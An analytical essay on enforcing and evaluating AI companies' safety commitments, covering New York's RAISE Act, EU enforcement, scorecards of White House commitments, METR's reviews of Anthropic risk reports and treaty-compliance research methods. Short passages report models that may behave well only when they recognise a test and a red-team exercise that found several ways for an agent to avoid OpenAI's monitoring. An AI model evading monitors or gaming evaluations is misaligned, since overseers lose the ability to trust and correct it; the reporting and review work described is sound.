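New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies most of California's approach, including the duty to comply with one's own framework. The New York State Senate's amended bill shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Before the amendment, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Mondaq. The attorney general enforces the law, and private citizens cannot sue under it.

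New York has done more than California to pay for detection. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and cover its running costs. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for a company that fails to file its disclosure. That is $365,000 a year, a negligible amount for a large AI company, but the law also prohibits an unregistered developer from operating a frontier model in the state.

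The enforcers have only just started work. New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, and registration was already open (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two. Congress could still displace these state laws, and California's law expressly yields to federal law where the two conflict.

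### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Meta declined to sign it but still has to meet the duties by some other means. A signatory that departs from the code has not necessarily broken the law, and can try to show that it met its duties in another way.

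Those duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. For models that were on the market before the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the invented company had a turnover of $20 billion, its maximum fine would be $600 million. With an even chance of detection, the expected fine alone would exceed a gain of $40 million if q were above about 13 percent. The Commission may set fines far below the maximum, and its powers were only four months old in December 2026, so there is little evidence about q. Even so, the EU is the only one of these jurisdictions where the fine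 might deter a large company even if breaking the promise did little damage to its reputation.

### Enforcement so far

The best-documented dispute under California's law began in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

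OpenAI denied any violation. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also operate independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that he did not find the wording ambiguous. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

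The Midas Project's reading may be right, but no court or regulator has publicly adopted it. The case mainly shows how loose wording lowers q. The model's release and OpenAI's rating of it were public, but an enforcer would first have to win an argument about what the framework meant. The law's good-faith exception would not settle that argument, because it covers statements about compliance rather than compliance itself.

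In September the group made a simpler allegation. OpenAI's regulatory framework, published in May, commits it to placing each new model in a risk tier for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the reports on three releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, and described the Preparedness Framework, which it had used to assess the models, as the foundation of its approach. Anyone can check the reports for the tiers, so a breach would almost certainly be detected, but the attorney general may not act. If he did and a court counted three violations, the fine would be at most $3 million. No public enforcement action seems to have followed either allegation by early December.

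On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed a separate lawsuit against OpenAI in a California court over the Hugging Face breach. Duball calls the case a class action, but according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST is suing in its own name under the state's Unfair Competition Law. LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer crime law through its AI agents, and it cites a new statute that prevents defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

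LASST wants an injunction rather than damages. Bot Mutiny reports that, to sue, LASST must show that it was injured itself, and that it points to dozens of hours its staff diverted to briefing regulators and the public. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The suit's central claim would be the same if OpenAI had never published a safety commitment, because unauthorised access to computers is illegal. A company that expects to be liable for hacking has less to gain from careless testing, so this liability reduces G and does not count as a penalty for breaking a promise. If the lawsuit makes OpenAI more careful, we should not credit its safety framework.

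From January 2027, California will publish some information about detection. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must produce one on whistleblower reports. Both will be anonymised, so outsiders may learn how often someone reported a problem but not which company it concerned.

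## Checking whether signatories did what they promised

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies that included "advancing privacy" and "protecting children". Almost any large technology company does something that fits those words. A checker has to turn such a promise into indicators, specific questions about the company's conduct that evidence can answer. They also have to decide where to look for evidence, when to stop, and what to conclude if they find none.

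The first comprehensive attempt was *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 signatories on all eight commitments. Several of their choices noticeably affected the scores.

### From promise to indicators

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored each company 1 or 0 on each one. They divided the red-teaming commitment into three questions: whether a company attacks its own models to find weaknesses, whether it brings in outside experts to do so, and whether the tests cover every risk the commitment lists, including a model's ability to copy itself. Amazon passed the first and failed the other two, a difference that a single question about red-teaming would have missed.

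The researchers then had to define what counted as keeping each promise. Under their criteria, a company "empowers" its trust and safety team if its documents identify such a team and indicate that it has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Criteria like these are more specific than the promises themselves, so a 0 sometimes means only that a company didn't meet the researchers' interpretation. Cohere had published tests of its model for toxicity and bias, but it got a 0 for reporting safety evaluations because the tests did not cover severe risks such as biological weapons. That interpretation is reasonable because the commitment mentions "dangerous capabilities", but Cohere could fairly object that the text doesn't specify how many kinds of test are enough.

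Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent. All four then settled the other 117 by discussion. The paper calls 76 percent substantial agreement, but slightly more than half of the final scores were 1s, so chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time. If careful readers of the same documents disagree on about a quarter of the items, a gap of one or two indicators between companies (3 to 7 percentage points) means very little. The researchers also refined their criteria while scoring. It is safer to test the criteria on two or three companies and finalize them before scoring the rest, because otherwise a checker can adjust a rule after seeing which companies it hurts.

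The number of indicators per commitment also affects the scores. Seven of the 30 indicators concern public reporting and only two concern rewards for outsiders who find flaws, so reporting counts three and a half times as much when every indicator has equal weight. Google then scores 77 percent and Microsoft 73. If every commitment has equal weight instead, Microsoft leads by 74 percent to 72.

Some promises did not apply to every signatory. Companies whose main models produced no audio or images automatically got full marks for watermarking, which helped make it the highest-scoring commitment, at 92 percent. The eight companies whose models did produce such content averaged 84 percent. Anthropic scored 24 out of 30 (80 percent), including four points it received automatically for items that did not apply to it. Without those four items, it would have scored 20 out of 26 (77 percent). Leaving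 out inapplicable items is better than awarding points for them, which credits companies for promises they never had to act on.

### Evidence and the cut-off date

The researchers scored each company only on what it had published about itself, excluding leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They did this partly because it seemed fairer, since each company could control its own score by deciding what to disclose. Using only company publications also makes the scoring easier to repeat. A checker who adds press reports will learn more about OpenAI than about Palantir because journalists write more about OpenAI.

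A score of 1 means only that the company published adequate evidence of doing something. Anthropic got a point for detecting insider threats because its safety policy indicated that it had a programme for this, but that doesn't show that the programme works. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps when a company was doing something else that worked against the same goal. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

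Asking the companies directly doesn't solve this. MIT Technology Review did so a year after the first signings, and six of the seven original signatories replied, but companies can judge their own work generously. Salesforce, for instance, publicly counted its bug bounty programme towards the commitments without specifying that the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic maintains a page that matches each of its commitments to its actions. This saves a checker a lot of searching, but they still have to judge whether the actions are enough.

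With a cut-off date, the checker judges every company on evidence available by the same day and can't wait for a favourite to improve. The White House study's cut-off was 31 December 2024, which gave 17 months to the seven companies that signed in July 2023, 15 to the eight that signed that September, and only five to Apple, which signed in July 2024. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, which may partly reflect its late start. Scoring each company a fixed number of months after it signed would avoid this problem, but the study would take longer.

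### What the White House study found

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* reports an average score of 52 percent across 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. All 16 reported what their models could do, which they had strong commercial reasons to do anyway. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

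The worst results concerned the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them has the model. The average here was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. In other words, the researchers found adequate public evidence for 8 of the 48 combinations of company and security indicator. (The paper's results section gives averages of 53.3 percent overall and 22.9 percent for weight security, mostly because its tables credit Palantir with all three security indicators while its text lists Palantir among the companies with none.)

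Signatories from July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with about 45 percent for those that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for non-members. The averages for the September group and for non-members would each be about a point lower without the disputed credit for Palantir.

These two findings are nearly the same, because the July group consisted of the Forum's six members and one non-member, Inflection. Inflection scored 37 percent, much like the companies that signed later. One company is thin evidence, but its score gives little reason to think that signing early made the difference. Forum membership also earned points directly, since the researchers accepted it as evidence on two indicators about sharing information. Those indicators account for about 5 points of the 34-point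 gap between members and non-members.

The researchers suspected that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. This is selection, where companies that find a promise easy to keep are more likely to make it. A compliance score cannot separate selection from the effect of the promise.

### What to do about silence

The study gave a 0 both to companies whose published evidence fell short and to companies that had published nothing relevant. The researchers acknowledged that a company in the second group might be keeping its promise without telling anyone. Their appendix gives a reason for every score, so readers can separate the two groups and recalculate. A company is called "silent" here if the researchers recorded finding no relevant evidence.

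| | Met | Silent | Evidence fell short | Score if silence is failure | Score if silent items are left out | Score if silence is compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 | 2 | 4 | 80% | 86% | 87% |
| Amazon | 20 | 6 | 4 | 67% | 83% | 87% |
| Apple | 4 | 14 | 12 | 13% | 25% | 60% |

Anthropic leads Amazon by 13 points in the published scores. Excluding items on which a company disclosed nothing cuts the lead to about 2 points, and counting those items as compliance eliminates it. So most of the measured difference between the two companies comes from what they disclosed. Apple is last under each method, but its true score could be almost anywhere between poor and middling.

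The more often companies that keep a promise publish evidence of it, the more strongly a company's silence suggests that it broke the promise. Suppose that 60 out of 100 companies run a programme to detect insider threats. If 90 percent of those 60 publish evidence of it, 6 companies with a programme stay silent alongside the 40 without one, so a silent company has only a 13 percent chance of having a programme. If just 30 percent publish, 42 companies with a programme stay silent, and the chance rises to 51 percent. A checker who treated silence as failure would then be wrong about half the time.

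Security is probably nearer to the second case, because describing defences in detail can help an attacker. The average of 17 percent for weight security is therefore weak evidence that companies left their models unprotected. However, the researchers pointed out that at least one company had met each of the security indicators using public documents, so the others could presumably have disclosed a little more without helping attackers much.

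Only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to disclose what they were doing. A company that published nothing on the items under that commitment broke its promise, whatever it did in private. Apple published nothing on 14 items, and three of them were of this kind, so its highest possible score is 50 percent rather than 60.

The fairest method is to count silence as failure where the signatory promised to disclose, mark it as unknown everywhere else, and publish the resulting range of scores. Readers will take a score as an estimate of how companies behave, and counting all silence as failure makes that estimate poor, even though it may well push companies to disclose more, which is the usual argument for it.

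### Delivery on the Seoul commitments

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit looks easier to check. An entry in METR's *Updates* dated 8 February 2025, two days before the summit opened, lists eight companies with published policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. All eight were among the sixteen original signatories or belonged to their corporate groups. The entry introduces the names with "including", so the list may be incomplete, and at least half of the signatories seem to have published something around the deadline.

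Other counts are just as defensible. METR's March survey includes ten of the sixteen original signatories (63 percent). By the end of 2025, 14 of the enlarged group of 20 (70 percent) had published some kind of document. That share falls to 60 percent without the documents from IBM and Samsung, which arguably do not qualify.

Only the February figure measures compliance with the deadline, because a framework that arrived in March was late. A later figure is the better measure of how many companies now have a framework. A rising percentage does not mean that companies became more punctual, and the first and last figures are hard to compare because the list of signatories changed.

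None of these counts measures what the frameworks contain, so a company could pass by publishing four vague pages. The Midas Project looked at the separate components of the promise, which is why it could find that most of the sixteen companies fell short even though most had published something. A proper scorecard for Seoul would have one indicator for publication and others for thresholds, the action each threshold triggers, and who is accountable. The companies had promised to publish these things, so a checker could fairly treat a missing threshold as a failure.

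### Review from inside

Outsiders need to see confidential material, not just public documents, to judge whether a company's tests are any good and whether its private evidence supports its public claims. METR has reviewed such material several times from Anthropic, which publishes reports on the risks from its models and lets outsiders examine the fuller versions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the misalignment it knew about would probably do little harm. It thought it very unlikely that it had missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and it expected its safeguards to limit much of the remaining danger. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026.

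Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. If the risk is low because capabilities are limited, the conclusion becomes less secure with each more powerful model, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same.

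The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if there was one, so the fact that those methods didn't find one gives little reassurance. Anthropic had itself noted that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would make the results look better than they should.

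The confidential version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A scorecard that relies on what a company chooses to disclose can therefore be too lenient, even though counting undisclosed items as failures can make it too harsh.

This inside review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report, so they could judge Anthropic's argument but not inspect the systems behind it. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but did not alter its conclusions. The veto still matters to anyone who reads several such reviews, because a company could use it to suppress the most damaging one, and outsiders might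 never learn that it existed.

METR has had more access in other reviews. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Reviewers with inside access do sometimes disagree with the company that grants it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that models automating AI research posed little risk of catastrophe, and did not think the company's report adequately supported that conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version and prepared an updated review that anticipated the changes.

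The deepest review of this kind came in November. METR had seen the private version of the August report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that misjudges whether it has reached a threshold can unintentionally fail to do what its policy requires at that point.

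In its public report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's private version put the central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. If METR's figure was right, the public statement was accurate, but it gave outside readers little idea of how close the company was to a factor of two.

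METR's greater access to Anthropic came with more secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. That may be true, but readers still have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning. METR had the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Any company that invites reviewers in could offer the same terms, which at least let readers know which conclusions they cannot check.

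Reviewers can also test a system themselves. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents, an exercise listed in METR's updates for October 2026. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and found that when they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI reported the same month that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Both before and after that change, OpenAI could have earned a 1 on a scorecard built from public documents by stating that it monitors its agents.

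## Estimating what signatories would have done anyway

Even thorough compliance checks can't establish what a company would have done without its commitment, because nobody can observe that. Political scientists have struggled for decades with the same problem when studying treaties. Their arguments apply fairly well to AI, but some of their methods need far more signatories than AI commitments have.

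### What high compliance can hide

In the early 1990s, several scholars of international law and politics argued that governments mostly keep their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. They inferred that clearer rules, more transparency and technical help do more for compliance than penalties. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* calls them the managerial school. It accepts that compliance is high but rejects the inference, on four grounds:

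1. Governments choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.
2. Most treaties therefore ask for only modest changes in behaviour.
3. A government gains little by breaking a treaty that asks for little, so compliance will be high whether or not anyone enforces it.
4. Deeper treaties make cheating more tempting, so they need more enforcement.

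If this is right, a good record on shallow treaties is almost no evidence that governments would keep deep ones.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom compare the managerial scholars to a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt the local orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Similarly, an AI company can keep a commitment without changing its behaviour by promising only the tests it already runs.

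The claim about deeper treaties rests on a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 percent. If one cheats on an agreement to cut them, the other retaliates by raising its own tariffs for a while. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5 percent survives if the retaliation lasts two periods. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the retaliation has to last longer. Beyond a cut of about 37 percent, even permanent retaliation does not deter cheating. In the cost-of-breach condition, a deeper promise raises G, and the signatory will break it unless the expected losses from breaking it rise as well.

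Several famous treaties required little that signatories would not have done anyway. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of American land-based missile launchers when the United States was not building any. A more demanding rule may need checks and penalties, as the regulation of oil tankers suggests. Between 1954 and 1978, an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but they discharged three to thirty times the limit or more. Regulators then required tankers to install separate ballast tanks. These were expensive and reduced cargo space, yet almost every owner complied. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

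### The managerial reply

Chayes and Chayes (1993) set out the managerial position in *On Compliance*. They concede that nobody can measure how often governments comply in general. It is unclear, for example, how much credit Iraq should get for respecting the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia after invading Iran and Kuwait. Their working assumption is that governments tend to comply. They argue that governments have too little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty, so officials usually follow the existing rule, and anyone who wants to break it has to win an argument first. They also argue that many breaches come from vague wording or a lack of capacity rather than a decision to cheat.

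One answer to the depth argument is that negotiating a treaty can change what a government wants. Before the ozone treaty talks, the US State Department had to clear its position with nine other government bodies, including NASA and the Department of Commerce. Officials who go through this process may discover interests they didn't know they had. If so, a government's plans on the day it signs already reflect part of the treaty's effect, and using them as the baseline underestimates how much the treaty changed.

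The same could happen with AI. During talks about a pledge, a company might learn that its rivals test for biological risks, start testing too, and sign three months later. An outsider would conclude that the pledge had changed nothing.

Downs and colleagues point out that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits them. They take this as a sign that the treaty asked for little. But companies that expected the treaty to take effect would also have cut early, which weakens this evidence for the depth argument. Downs and colleagues do have good examples of deliberate cheating. Japan built one cruiser 20 percent larger than it had announced under a naval treaty, which is hard to blame on vague wording.

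Early compliance therefore does not show that a promise failed, and researchers have to compare signatories with something else.

### Article VIII, and who chooses to sign

The best-studied comparison concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding treaty. A country that accepts the article promises to let people obtain foreign currency for imports, interest payments and other routine international transactions. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and the IMF offers no direct reward for it.

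The counts in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) imply that signatories restricted such payments in 26 percent of yearly observations between 1967 and 1997, compared with 76 percent for non-signatories, a raw difference of 50 percentage points.

Part of the gap exists because richer and more stable countries have less reason to impose restrictions. *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) therefore adjusts for economic conditions such as growth and the balance of payments. Simmons estimated that an otherwise average country had an 87 percent chance of imposing restrictions if it had not signed and a 69 percent chance if it had, a difference of 18 points. The effect peaked at about 27 points two years after a country's last restriction and had almost disappeared by the sixth year. She argues that signing works because it puts a government's reputation with investors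 at risk.

Von Stein objected that the IMF usually encourages countries to sign only after they have removed most of their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in the last few years before signing. She compares this selection to testing a drug by letting people decide whether to take it, when those who choose the drug already differ from those who don't.

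Adjusting for the economy does not solve this if governments also differ in ways that nobody measured, such as how determined they are to open their markets. Von Stein therefore modelled the decisions to sign and to restrict payments together, allowing the unexplained parts of the two to be correlated. If countries that were surprisingly keen to sign were also surprisingly unlikely to impose restrictions, some unmeasured trait probably influenced both. She found such a correlation among signatories. After correcting for it, she estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing after that.

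She concluded that Article VIII mainly works as a screen. Joining takes enough effort to keep out governments that would not comply, so investors can use a signature to judge which governments to trust, even if signing hardly changes what those governments do.

Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. A government may sign because it intends to comply, and then keep its promise in a crisis only because it signed. They also argued that governments may have lifted restrictions early because they were about to sign, which would be an effect of the treaty.

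Their statistical criticism was more damaging. When they removed the correction for selection from von Stein's model, her first-year estimate rose by only about 4 points. Most of the difference from the original result came from other choices, especially how each model handled the passage of time. They also showed that one of her variables predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes such a model unreliable.

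Simmons and Hopkins then matched signatories with countries that did not sign but had similar economies and the same record of restrictions over the four years before signing. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories. A year after signing, these signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to have restrictions, though the margin of error ran from 4 to 43 points. Matching can account only for measured traits, so they added rough indicators of political will, such as membership of the main world trade agreement.

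Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, revisited the dispute with a model that allows for unmeasured traits but makes less rigid assumptions about them, and found that both sides were partly right. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions by about 6 percentage points among the countries that signed, and the effect lasted for a decade. The reduction would have been larger, about 10 points, among those that did not sign.

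| Estimate | How it deals with selection | Reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | Not at all | 50 points |
| Simmons | Adjusts for economic conditions | 18 points, with a peak of 27 |
| Von Stein | Models unmeasured traits, with strong assumptions | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matches similar countries | 24 points a year after signing |
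| Braumoeller and colleagues | Models unmeasured traits, with weaker assumptions | 6 points for signatories |

The estimates cover slightly different periods and groups, so they are not strictly comparable. The last one is probably the most credible, because it accounts for traits that matching can't. But the estimated effect is about half the raw gap or less with every method, even with thirty years of data on up to 133 countries. Anyone who credits a pledge with the whole difference between AI companies that signed it and those that didn't is likely to be badly wrong. The same problem arises in studies of voluntary corporate programmes.

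### Difference-in-differences

One common way to reduce the problem is to compare how much each group changed, rather than where it ended up. Suppose that researchers record how many companies let outsiders test their models, before and after some of them sign a pledge to do so:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Non-signatories | 30% | 55% | 25 points |

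The signatories improved by 30 points, while non-signatories improved by 25 points without the pledge, perhaps because customers had begun to ask for outside tests. The pledge's estimated effect is the difference between these changes, or 5 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as the signatories' 10-point head start.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the pledge the signatories would have improved by the same 25 points as non-signatories. Nobody can check this directly. If the signatories were more worried about safety and would have gained 28 points anyway, the true effect is only 2 points. The estimate can also be too low. If non-signatories copied the signatories, and 5 of their 25 points came from copying, the pledge raised the signatories' rate by 10 points rather than the estimated 5.

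Researchers usually check whether signatories and non-signatories were moving together in the years before signing. For Article VIII, this check would raise doubts, because future signatories were already dropping their restrictions quickly before they signed. A study that measured change from one year before signing would miss most of that improvement, while one that measured from five years before would attribute much of it to the treaty. Researchers need to know why governments acted early to choose between these starting dates.

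### What treaties achieve on average

Investors may punish a government that blocks foreign payments, but they have less reason to care whether it keeps its human rights promises. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) examined 166 countries over nearly forty years and found that violations of human rights treaties were common. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally behaved better than those that had not, but Hathaway called the difference "not very large" in a later summary. Countries that had ratified the convention against torture had, on average, almost the same record of torture as the rest.

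Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks replied in 2003 that the date of ratification is a poor guide to when a treaty starts to work, because governments often bring its rules into their own law gradually. They also warned that a treaty can lead to better reporting of abuses, which makes a country's record look worse even if its conduct improves. This second objection applies strongly to AI, because a company that promises to disclose dangerous incidents will appear to have more of them than a rival that does not disclose them.

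Hathaway's results show that a government can ratify a human rights treaty and go on torturing people, so a signature can't be treated as evidence of good conduct. The results do not prove that such treaties are useless.

In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the broadest review of treaties' effects. According to the lead author's account for Democracy Without Borders, the work took ten years and drew 224 quantitative studies from 24,096 records. The researchers pooled results from the 82 better studies. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended results, and that only those on trade and finance consistently succeed. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed potential to make treaties in other fields, such as the environment and human rights, more effective.

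This broadly supports the argument that ambitious promises need enforcement, but formal penalties may not be essential. Article VIII belongs to finance, a field where treaties have been effective, yet the IMF seldom uses its formal powers against countries that break it. Simmons thinks markets do most of the enforcing. The review also found that effective treaties worked more through social pressure and shared norms than through slow legal processes. The average result for treaties is a reason to start out sceptical of an AI pledge with no penalties, but the exceptions suggest checking whether customers or investors would react to a breach.

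### Why these methods strain on AI

Many treaties leave out a large group of the world's nearly 200 countries, and researchers can compare that group with the signatories. This comparison is harder for AI commitments, because only a few dozen companies build advanced AI models and nearly every leading American developer signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments. The companies that did not sign differ from the signatories in size, customers and home government, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what the signatories would have done anyway.

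Small numbers also make the results unstable. If 20 companies signed the invented pledge, an effect of 5 percentage points amounts to one company. If only five comparable companies did not sign, a policy change at one of them moves the comparison group by 20 percentage points and can turn a positive estimate into a negative one. No statistical technique will fix this, because the missing information does not exist.

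AI companies also watch each other closely and hire each other's staff, so good practices can spread quickly to non-signatories. And a new law or a frightening incident can affect the whole industry within weeks of a pledge. Researchers therefore have to rely on weaker methods and combine the results.

### Comparisons within one company

A company's promises usually cover only some of its activities. Comparing the covered activities with the rest holds constant many factors that differ between companies, such as wealth, leadership and culture.

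Suppose a company promises to test whether its models can help with biological weapons but makes no promise about political manipulation. Before the promise, its staff spend 100 hours per model on each kind of test. Afterwards they spend 180 hours on biology and 150 on manipulation. Biology testing grew by 80 hours and manipulation testing by 50, so the promise's estimated effect is 30 extra hours of biology testing per model.

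That estimate could still be misleading. Without the promise, the company might have spent 165 hours on each kind of testing, and the promise might have led managers to move 15 hours from manipulation to biology. The promise would then have added 15 hours of biology testing, half the estimate, without increasing total testing. Checking the company's total testing hours would reveal this. It is harder to rule out that the company made a promise about biology because it already planned to do more there, which is the same selection problem on a smaller scale.

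Changes to safety frameworks allow this kind of comparison. OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025 but kept biological weapons in its framework. If its testing for manipulation then fell relative to its testing for biological risks, that would be some evidence that the earlier commitment had affected its behaviour. It would not be conclusive, because OpenAI may have lost interest in manipulation before it dropped the category.

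### Timing

If a dated commitment changes behaviour, we would expect the change around that date. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* uses this idea to study a treaty that has no good comparison group. It examines whether global cigarette consumption departed from its earlier trend after countries adopted the treaty. It also separates the question of whether the treaty's policies reduce smoking from the question of whether countries needed the treaty to adopt them. AI researchers should make the same distinction. Outside testing may make models safer, but a pledge to allow it has no effect if companies would have allowed it anyway.

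The cluster of safety frameworks published around the Seoul deadline is evidence that the commitment had an effect, but the companies might have published them anyway, but later. If a company released its framework in February 2025 and would otherwise have released it in June, the deadline brought publication forward by four months. That is a much smaller effect than producing a framework that would never have existed.

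A change at a deadline is better evidence that the commitment caused it if nothing else happened around that date, or if only the companies with a deadline changed. The Seoul deadline coincided with a summit attended by ministers and journalists, and the EU was drafting its code of practice for AI companies during the same months, so either could also have prompted companies to act.

### Process tracing

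When only one decision matters, investigating it may be more useful than comparing companies. Process tracing means using memos, meeting notes and interviews to reconstruct how a decision was made, then asking which explanation best fits these records. The most useful evidence is likely to exist if the commitment drove the decision and unlikely to exist otherwise.

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change our minds:

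odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the commitment drove the decision ÷ chance of the evidence if it did not)

In a hypothetical case, an AI company delays a launch by three weeks after a worrying biology test. Because launches slip for many reasons, an investigator initially puts the odds that the company's safety framework drove the delay at 1 to 3, a probability of 25 percent. She then finds a memo, written before the decision, in which a manager asks for more time because the framework requires another safeguard. She estimates a 50 percent chance that such a memo would exist if the framework drove the delay, and a 10 percent chance if it did not, since a manager might use the framework as an excuse for an unfinished product. The memo is therefore five times as likely if the framework drove the delay, which raises the odds to 5 to 3, a probability of about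 63 percent.

A press release praising the company's caution would be much weaker evidence, because the company would probably issue one whether or not the framework caused the delay. If the release were only 1.2 times as likely when the framework was the cause, it would raise the original 25 percent to about 29. Evidence can also reduce the probability. Suppose she reads the memo and then learns that engineers found a serious bug the same week, which is twice as likely if something other than the framework caused the delay. The odds that the framework was the cause fall to 5 to 6, or about 45 percent.

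The manager may have sincerely asked for a delay because of the framework, but if the bug would have held up the launch for three weeks anyway, the framework had no effect on the date. So the investigator also has to find out how long the repair took. If it took four days, the framework could still account for most of the delay.

She should not multiply by five again for every document that mentions the framework. Ten emails that repeat the manager's argument are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. She also needs to know who chose the documents. If a company releases only flattering ones, she is likely to see them whatever really happened, so she should use a ratio much closer to one. Court records and former employees can help, although people who sue a company or leave it have their own reasons for what they reveal. This method suits OpenAI's 2026 pause on work with Astra, but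 most of the public evidence about the pause comes from OpenAI.

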